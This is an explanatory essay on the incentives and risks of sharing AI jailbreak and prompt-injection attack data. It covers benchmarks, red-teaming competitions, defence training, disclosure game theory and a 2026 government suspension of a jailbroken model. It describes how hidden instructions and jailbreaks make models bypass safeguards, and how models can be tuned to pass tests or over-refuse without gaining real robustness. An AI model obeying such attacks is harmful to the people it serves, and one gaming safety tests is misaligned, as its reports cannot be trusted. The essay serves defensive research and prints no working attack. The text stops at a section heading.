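# Incentives to share AI attack data when disclosure is risky

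## Jailbreaks, attack data and the collections that depend on them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Many also run separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The word comes from smartphones, where it meant removing the restrictions that a manufacturer had put on the device (*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, 2024). Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that attacks on language models work through ordinary language and need no conventional software flaw, so they apply to a wide range of systems.

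Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or a payment system) reads them while working for someone else. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, look for both kinds of attack, and some of the largest collections include both.

Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can keep reusing it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on model risks, has drafted a scale for how widely a jailbreak works. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft covers jailbreaks that unlock cyber-attack abilities and scores their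 scope from zero to three. A score of zero means the jailbreak works for one specific action or target and cannot be adapted to another. A score of three means it works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of attack.

People often also call a jailbreak "universal" when it transfers from one model to another, which is a separate property. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes one attack that succeeded repeatedly with only the request changed. It worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of the tested behaviours with three Google models, and on 33% with a model from Cohere and one from Meta. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that attacks that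 worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. So a developer has reason to care about attacks on its rivals' models, especially the models that are hardest to break.

Attack data are records of such attacks: prompts, transcripts, methods, and signs of who is attacking. A pool is any shared collection of them to which several parties can contribute. An invented record in a pool might look like this:

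| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target model | Model A, version 2 |
| Kind of harm | Fraud |
| Outcome | Model complied in 6 of 10 tries |
| Date found | 4 May 2026 |
| Fixed? | Yes, on 22 May 2026 |
| Text of the attack | (sealed) |

Real records are longer than the invented one. JailbreakBench, an open academic project, stores the prompt, the model's response, a judgment of whether the attack worked, and details such as the success rate and the number of tries, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The last line of the invented record matters most because it contains the text that both defenders and criminals need to reproduce the attack. The other lines are less dangerous, but a reader can still learn from them which model fails at what.

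An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that measures how a model behaves, here under attack. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, which they built for the engineering consortium MLCommons, shows how attack data enter into one. It starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The testers send each request to a model as it stands, then disguise it with known jailbreaks and send it again. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

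RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard. Across eight models whose weights anyone can download, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

### Defence material and test items

A developer who receives an attack can use it to build a defence, usually by training the model on it until the model refuses (adversarial training) or by training a filter to recognise similar attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends JailbreakBench's records as a starting set for adversarial training. Many companies can train on the same attacks, because one company's use leaves them all available to the others.

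Economists classify goods that many people can use at once by whether anyone can be shut out. Nobody can be shut out of a public good, such as street lighting, but the owners of a club good, such as a subscription television channel, can turn non-members away. Attack data are a public good if the contributor puts them on an open website and a club good if the contributor puts them behind a members' login, at least until somebody leaks them.

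The difference matters because of free-riding, which means using what others contribute while contributing nothing. A company can train on every open dataset without sharing its own findings, and its models benefit as much as those of a company that spent months finding and publishing attacks. A club can at least threaten to expel a member that does this, if the other members can tell that it is withholding findings.

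If a developer has already trained its model to block the exact attack in a test, passing the test doesn't show whether the model would block a new attack. Maple and colleagues describe this problem for open benchmarks generally. Developers can train against published prompts and tune their models to score well with published automated judges, which raises scores without any gain in robustness. Maple and colleagues add that a model may learn to recognise the look of a jailbreak and refuse any prompt that has it, even when the underlying question is harmless. Three of the larger models in their own study gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and this kind of refusal is one of several explanations they leave open.

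Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so a published test can end up in the training data without anyone choosing to put it there. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, gives this as the reason for keeping its test items private.

Anthropic publicly released transcripts of people attacking its own models, and a Stanford leaderboard later turned them into a fixed test. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of such tests, lists 995 items and 81 tested subjects. It also lists the test as saturated, meaning that models do too well on it for the scores to separate them. Exposure may not be the only cause, since newer models may simply be better at refusing attacks from that period, and the entry does not separate the two explanations. Tests also become outdated without any leak, because attackers change their methods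 while the items stay the same. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that a good result on fixed tests of this kind can give a "false sense of security". The speaker was recommending Gray Swan's competitions, but CAISI, which has no product to sell, also holds that security tests must keep changing to match real adversaries.

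A test item becomes less useful once developers see it. An evaluator can run the same private test on a hundred models and still have a good test, as long as the developers never read the items. (This is hard to ensure, because a test run through a developer's own service sends every item to that developer's computers.) A pool of tests is therefore most useful when it excludes the companies that most want to see it, whereas a pool of defence material does more good with each defender it admits. A developer cannot use the same attack for both purposes, because an attack it has trained on no longer works as a test of its model. MLCommons addresses this in its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, by dividing more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official set.

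### Who may use the pools

The most accessible collections of attack data are open research datasets. Early studies took their jailbreaks from Twitter, Reddit, Discord and similar sites, where users had shared them with one another. More orderly collections followed. *Behind the Mask* (2025) gives the sizes of two early ones. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 prompts, most of them fairly blunt harmful requests. JailbreakBench, from 2024, has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones for comparison. JailbreakBench's creators also opened a repository of working attacks and invited others to add to it, though many researchers have hesitated to publish attacks because they could be misused.

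Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) released a far larger collection, JailbreakDB, in *SoK*. It holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, along with 1,094,122 harmless prompts. They expanded the older collections as well as merging them, so the total is a poor guide to the number of distinct attacks. Companies have started to contribute open tests as well. In December 2026 NVIDIA put Model Risk Bench on GitHub, a set of risk definitions, tests and training tools that it developed with Microsoft and other firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Evaluators also build on open material. The safety index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced combines four public evaluations with one adversarial test of the company's own.

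Public red-teaming competitions let almost anyone contribute but restrict who can use the results. Gray Swan runs the best-known series, the Arena. Its tracker lists 19 challenges since September 2024, 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, 147 tested models and more than $1 million in prizes. The company then uses the attacks in tests whose items it keeps private.

Only a small share of the successful attacks from the challenge of March and April 2025 were kept for testing. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, for a prize pool of $171,800. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers applied a stricter automated judge to these and took up to five good attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which left 4,700. They planned to release test cases publicly but to keep the leaderboard private and refresh it from later competitions. A later,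 smaller contest concentrated on injections hidden in outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that it produced 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants, after duplicates were removed. The smaller figures are more useful to anyone thinking of pooling attacks, because millions of conversations contain only a few thousand attacks that a tester would want to keep.

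Some exchanges are open only to members. Under a voluntary 2025 agreement, member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) share information with one another about weaknesses in their models. The FMF's *Progress Update* mentions "jailbreak repositories" among the things they have shared, but it doesn't give the number of records or show who contributed what, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is. The FMF plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models.

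Finally, a finder can report a jailbreak to the one developer whose model it breaks. This is barely a pool, since the developer alone decides whether anybody else hears of it. Anthropic has two such routes. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a tightly closed programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a more open, unpaid one for those involving cyber-attacks. The article doesn't give the number of reports to either. Its writers, who have reported jailbreaks themselves, complain that they had to go through personal contacts and that developers often provide no clear way to reach the right team.

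All of this sharing is voluntary. It differs from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes much the same distinction and adds that the Forum has no part in mandatory reporting.

### Who holds the attacks

Developers hold records of attacks on their own models, gathered from internal testing and from monitoring what users try. They want to make their models harder to attack without revealing where the current ones fail. Some also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, is co-sponsoring one with other developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

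Evaluators such as Gray Swan and MLCommons hold private tests and want them to keep distinguishing good models from bad ones. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its security platform. Academics hold new methods and datasets and want to publish work that others can check, which pushes them towards openness. JailbreakBench made open release a condition of submitting an attack.

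Hobbyists hold working prompts, often new ones, and seem to want a mixture of unrestricted answers, status among their peers and prize money. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that found 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims that the Arena has more than 23,000 people. Governments gather data as partners in the competitions and want a way to measure security without relying on the developer's word. CAISI, for instance, helped to analyse the injection contest and receives data from it, including the strategies that participants submitted.

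A new, unpatched attack that works on many models would do the most for a common defence, but it is also the attack its holder has most reason to guard. The holder can publish it, enter it in a competition, share it with fellow members of a club, tell one developer, or say nothing. Defenders have to see the attack to build a defence from it, but anyone who sees it could use it or pass it on, which leaves open the question of who would contribute one.

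## How much a disclosed attack helps defenders and attackers

Society gains from a disclosed attack if defenders use it to prevent more harm than the additional harm attackers cause with it, leaving aside evaluators' loss of a test item. The contributor's own losses, such as legal trouble or help to a rival, are considered separately because a disclosure that benefits everyone else can still hurt the contributor.

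### From a few examples to a defence

A filter trained on one jailbreak prompt may block only that prompt. To block the method behind it, a developer needs many variants, which a language model can write. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) called generating these variants "proliferation" and tested how much it helps in *Rapid Response*.

The study tested six known jailbreak methods on GPT-4o and two smaller open models. A separate filter screened each user's input before it reached the model. For each method, the researchers picked a few successful attacks, sometimes only one, and had another language model try to write 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They used the examples and imitations, along with harmless prompts, to adapt the filter. Then they attacked again with the same methods applied to new requests, and with altered versions of the methods, which they had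 not used to adapt the filter.

Of the five defences Peng and colleagues compared, retraining the filter worked best. After training on one example of each method, it reduced the attackers' success rate by an average of 99.6% for the original methods and 93.6% for altered ones. A less resource-intensive defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block, also did well against the original methods but lost much more of its effect against altered ones. A filter retrained on the examples alone let through about 12% of attacks, while one retrained with the full set of imitations let through about 1.3% and refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

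Most of the benefit therefore came from the first example of a method. But Peng and colleagues wrote that using this approach outside the laboratory requires the developer to notice the attack quickly and the harm to build up gradually. If a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, a fix made after the first successful attack comes too late. They also left open how well the defence would hold up against attackers who know how it works and design attacks to get around it.

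Later research has mostly studied attackers who adapt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing filter on 300 jailbreak prompts of kinds it had not learned to catch, and concluded that filters need continual updating. The system in *DARWIN* (2026) does this by running an attacker that keeps producing new jailbreaks and training the filter on them. The filter caught 95.0% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks, but a patient attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through.

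Some models that look safe against a fixed list of attacks do very badly against an attacker that learns from its failures. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time, while an automated attacker that had learned by trial and error succeeded 94% of the time. The paper's training method cut the 94% to 1%, but when it was applied to another model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, the adaptive attacker still succeeded 33% of the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Davies reported that the team had broken every frontier model it tried, although developers' fixes had made this much harder. Disclosing an attack seems to help a developer make the next attack harder, but not to stop attacks altogether.

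### Which attacks teach the most

Researchers usually rank jailbreaks by how often they succeed. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks them by how much safer a model becomes when its developer builds a defence from them. This is hard to measure one attack at a time, because two attacks may expose the same weakness, and then the second adds nothing.

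Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Imagine adding the attacks to the defence one by one, and note how much each improves it at the moment it joins. The Shapley value of an attack is its average improvement over every possible order:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

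Here n is the number of attacks, v is the safety gain from a set of attacks, P is the set of attacks that came before attack i, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

In a hypothetical example, attacks A and B exploit the same weakness, and training on either or both cuts the jailbreak success rate by 30 percentage points. Attack C exploits a different weakness, and training on it alone cuts the rate by 18 points. Training on all three cuts it by 48 points.

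| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** | **18** |

C gets the most credit even though it is the weakest of the three on its own. The three values add up to the whole gain of 48. A developer that considered only what it would lose by dropping a single attack would value both A and B at zero, because each makes up for the loss of the other. It might then drop both and lose 30 points.

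Attacks can also be worth more together if each covers a gap that the other leaves. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the attacks with the highest individual credit often did not produce the best set. In simulations with 20 attacks, a simple search that repeatedly added whichever attack helped most at that point came closer to the best set.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the attacks that succeeded most often were not the most useful for building defences. They measured how often each of ten categories of attack broke an undefended Llama-3-8B, a small open model. For each category, they then built a defence by putting examples from that category alone in the model's prompt. The ranking by attack success and the ranking by usefulness for defence had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The most successful category, which worked 62% of the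 time, ranked seventh for defence, and a category that had never worked ranked second.

This evidence is weak, however. With only ten categories, a measured correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. The defences were also close in quality, with the best category scoring 0.904 on a scale from zero to one and the seventh scoring 0.846. The test also used each category's value by itself, not its Shapley value. The result is a reason to doubt that success rates are a good guide, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

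In a second test, on the model Ministral-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues compared defences built from different sets of attack categories. Choosing the categories with the highest success rates worked poorly for sets of two but fairly well for sets of four. The score combined resistance to attack with willingness to answer harmless questions, and the undefended model got 0.20. A defence built from the two most successful categories scored 0.57, slightly below the average of five random pairs (0.62) and far below the best pair they found (0.85). A defence built from the four most successful categories scored 0.86, against a best of 0.94.

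Exact Shapley values take a lot of work to compute, because someone has to build and test a defence from every possible set of attacks, and ten attacks form 1,024 sets. Zhou and colleagues measured only some of the sets and trained a small model to predict the values of the rest. In their test on a real language model, 150 measured sets were enough to predict about 83% of the variation among the others.

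The values also apply only to one model and one kind of defence. In the invented example, B is worth 30 points to a developer who has neither A nor B, and nothing to one who already has A. A contributor who can't see what the other pool members have can't tell which case applies.

### What attackers gain

Suppose 100 people would misuse a certain jailbreak and 20 of them already have it. If nobody discloses it, the developer discovers it after 200 days, and by then the 20 have had 4,000 attacker-days of use (20 × 200). If somebody publishes it and the developer takes 10 days to fix it, all 100 can use it for 10 days, which makes 1,000 attacker-days, so publication helps. But if the fix takes 60 days, the total is 6,000 and publication does harm.

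Telling only the developer would result in 200 attacker-days with the quick fix and 1,200 with the slow one. In either case, this is fewer than with publication or silence. The numbers are invented, and they assume that the fix works completely and that only one model is at risk.

The effect of disclosing an attack depends first on how many attackers would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this counterfactual possession. They argue that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to have discovered it. Automation is making that group larger. The system in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned 30 jailbreak papers into working code in about 28 minutes each, with success rates very close to the published ones. The system is meant for testing models, but an attacker could presumably build something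 similar, so leaving the code out of a paper gives less protection than it used to.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The methods behind those prompts still work in new wording, so a new prompt that uses a known method tells attackers little, but a new method can give them many prompts.

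Attackers may also find the attack themselves later. For software flaws, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that independent parties rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, with rates from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. CyberScoop reported a lower figure from the think tank RAND, which studied a stockpile of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Other people had discovered about 5.7% of the stockpile after a year and 40% after 14 years.

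A finder who keeps quiet about an attack keeps it from most criminals if rediscovery is rare, but mostly just leaves the developer uninformed if rediscovery is common. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents can now find the same software flaw independently and cheaply, which would make both estimates too low for today. The rate for jailbreaks could be quite different, and may well be higher, because many people who look for jailbreaks start from the same public methods.

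An attack that works on several developers' models is more useful to attackers, and they can keep using it on other models after one developer fixes it. Timm and colleagues found that some building blocks of attacks were broadly effective, while the effectiveness of others varied by model and kind of harm. Someone who has tested an attack on only one model therefore can't tell how many others it works on.

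Models also differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The same attack is therefore worth more to some developers than to others. A jailbreak made from public parts teaches little to a developer who already blocks it, while the maker of a weaker model can use it immediately, though it may be only one of hundreds that work. Attackers gain little from a new jailbreak for a strong model if a weak model will give them the same help.

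The last factor is the speed of the fix, which differs between software and AI models. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the patch removes the flaw completely and often reaches users through automatic updates. A jailbroken model has no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer retrains the model or its filter. This makes the attack less likely to work, but altered versions may still get through. Retraining can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

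When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change the system once for everybody, without waiting for users to install anything. The change also reveals less to attackers than a software patch does. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to locate the flaw, and Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Users of a hosted model never see the repair, so an attacker learns only that a prompt has stopped working. These advantages don't apply to models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update their copies.

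AI Frontiers says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. For hosted models, that seems right if "fix" means blocking the reported attack. Blocking the method behind it takes longer and may not fully succeed.

### Models of openness and early access

Security experts have long held that hiding how a system works does little to protect it, because outsiders then can't find and report its flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned this view into a game. Some of the people searching for flaws are good and report what they find, while others are bad and exploit it or sell it. Each searcher chooses a system to examine, or none. Open systems cost nothing to examine, and closed ones cost something, such as extra work or the risk of a lawsuit. When several people search the same system, their chances of being first depend on their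 skill:

chance of searcher i = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)]

where s is a searcher's skill and w is a weight that rises with it.

The result comes from the assumption that bad searchers usually earn more from a flaw than good ones. If a flaw is worth 3 to a bad searcher and 1 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 2, only the bad searcher has a reason to examine it. Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers, a bad searcher is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, whenever each searcher makes the best choice given what the others do. The number of searchers can be fairly small. If five people on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

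The proof requires that at least some good searchers can examine open systems at no cost. If every searcher faces even a small cost, the proof no longer automatically holds, although Park and Park think its conclusion would still hold in practice. They also assume that a flaw gets fixed once a good searcher reports it.

Landolt and colleagues studied timing with a game in which an AI company decides when to release a model that helps people find software flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch. If the company gives the model to both sides at once, both get faster, but the defender still has more steps to complete. Simultaneous release therefore doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, while releasing the model to the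 defender first helps.

The game assumes that whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, and that each can see the other's progress. Landolt and colleagues took their figures for how much AI speeds up each step from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result is also about access to AI models, and applying it to jailbreaks requires a further inference. Still, a developer who receives a jailbreak before the public does has the same kind of head start.

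Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful about publication. They offer a list of factors but no formal model, and tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that many misuses of AI have no good fix. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

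A developer could follow all three arguments by letting outsiders test its models freely, in line with Park and Park's result, receiving their findings privately to get the head start that Landolt and colleagues describe, and leaving the most dangerous methods unpublished. The remaining disagreement is about repair. Park and Park count it as a success when a well-intentioned searcher finds the flaw first, but this helps only if somebody can then fix it. Jailbreaks are harder to repair than most software flaws, but easier to repair than people's trust in voices, because one company controls each hosted model. For jailbreaks, Park and Park's argument is therefore strongest when the model is hosted and its developer responds quickly, while Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts apply most to models that anyone can download.

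### When many finders decide separately

Several people may know the same attack, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much publication even when everybody means well. Each person estimates the net benefit of publication and acts on that estimate, which may be too high or too low. If publication would do more harm than good, it takes only one person who wrongly thinks otherwise to publish the attack, even if everyone else is cautious.

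If p is the chance that one finder wrongly expects a benefit, and N finders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If publishing a jailbreak would do 1 unit of net harm, and finders' estimates of that harm have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a finder will wrongly expect a net benefit about 16% of the time.

| Number of finders | Chance that at least one publishes |
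|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, the finder with the highest estimate makes the decision, even though the finders' estimates are right on average and none of them is selfish or reckless.

Finders of a jailbreak can't easily solve this problem by talking to one another, because they often don't know who else has it, and describing an attack in order to discuss it already discloses it. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each finder, acting alone, publish only if the estimated benefit clears a higher bar. In their model, where publication is as likely beforehand to be good as bad, the best bar for four finders is an estimated benefit of 1. That bar lowers the chance that one of the four publishes the harmful jailbreak from 50% to about 9%. It also prevents some good publications. If publishing would bring a benefit of 1 unit, the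 chance that somebody publishes falls from nearly 100% to about 94%.

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic member could then block a disclosure that would do good.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. The formula also assumes that people err independently. Finders who read the same research and visit the same forums will often make the same mistake, so ten of them may behave more like three or four independent ones. If publication would do good, having many finders is no problem, because one of them will almost certainly publish.

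An attack that is easy to discover has more finders, so someone is more likely to publish it. But criminals are also more likely to have it already, so publication does less damage. The curse is most harmful for attacks that many well-meaning researchers find and few criminals do. A researcher who finds such an attack may reason that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore this reasoning and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If each of ten finders publishes because the other nine might, the attack becomes public even when all ten think it shouldn't.

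## Commercial and legal risks to the contributor

Disclosing an attack can help others but harm the contributor. A developer that shares an attack on its own model may lose customers or help a rival catch up, and an outsider who tests a model may face legal action. Governments can also react to a reported attack more strongly than the finder or the developer expected, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

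### Lost customers and lost advantages

Suppose two developers each have 40 undiscovered weaknesses in their models. One searches, finds 12, fixes them and reports them. The other doesn't search. A customer who counts public reports sees 12 flaws against none, and may buy the less safe model.

AI Frontiers argues that this incentive affects how developers treat reports from outsiders. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, so they have a reason to understate how serious a successful jailbreak is. The article is by people whose own findings have been disputed, and it doesn't measure how much business developers lose when a jailbreak is disclosed.

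Independent tests, such as those behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, reduce this loss because customers can learn about a weakness even if the developer doesn't disclose it. A developer that already ranks badly on such a leaderboard has less to lose by sharing what it knows.

A developer may also keep safety findings to itself because they are worth money. Business customers want a model that resists attacks without refusing ordinary requests, and a company that knows how to build one can charge for it. Sharing attack data could quickly give this advantage to rivals. In tests by Peng and colleagues, one example of a jailbreak method was enough to build a good defence against it, so a rival could defend in a day against an attack that took the contributor months to find.

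The best evidence that companies hoard safety findings comes from the autonomous vehicle industry. Companies there record crashes and near-crashes, and could make one another's cars safer by exchanging the records, but they rarely do. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with such records. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their company. Twelve interviews can show that this motive exists, but not how common it is. Sandhaus and colleagues suggested that the industry work out which safety knowledge should be public, and that somebody help companies with the cost of preparing data for others.

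There is less evidence about AI developers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. The report was about research papers in general, and different rules may apply to attack data.

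Many findings stay unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes time away from other research, and some results are too minor to justify it. Publishing jailbreaks may also help criminals, which is not a concern with crash records. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from the fact that a developer has published nothing. Private offers to exchange data would be a better test. A developer worried about criminals should still be willing to share an attack with a rival's safety team in confidence, whereas one protecting an advantage would refuse.

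Sharing the data later could let the contributor keep part of its advantage, but it would also leave users of other models exposed for longer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

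By 11 June, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

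Other accounts make the contact look less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials to share its report, and that at least five other companies called too. A Politico source cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Reuters also heard that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Amazon did not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

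On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. According to the company's side, this was the first it had heard of a national security threat, but an official told Axios that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade it. The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

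The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work that its filters blocked as a precaution.

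Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. CyberScoop reported that she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the order. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

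The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report.

On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, another Reuters story, quotes from the Commerce Secretary's letter withdrawing the controls and reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and inform it of malicious activity.

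Other companies can draw only tentative lessons from this single case. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and might have treated another developer differently. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to an export order, but people who find a jailbreak may conclude that they lose control of it once a government knows. A finder who only wants a fix now has a reason to tell only the developer, while a company that wants to damage a competitor has seen how much a call to officials can do. Before contributing to a pool, members may therefore want to know whether other members can pass their findings to a government.

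The episode gives developers a reason to keep their own weaknesses secret, because it shows that a company can lose its best product for more than two weeks over a minor jailbreak. But it also gives them a reason to share. Anthropic did not choose to disclose this jailbreak. Another company found it within days, so silence would have given little protection, and a developer that had already shared the attack and started on a fix would have been in a better position to answer officials.

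Anthropic proposes to remedy this with a more predictable process. It said on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent, fair law based on technical facts. It has also begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A known threshold for government action would let a contributor estimate beforehand what a report might lead to.

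Export controls can also restrict sharing. Luta Security points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013, its members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods, but the wording was so broad that it also covered disclosing software flaws to the people who could fix them. Moussouris was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

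### Lawsuits over known flaws

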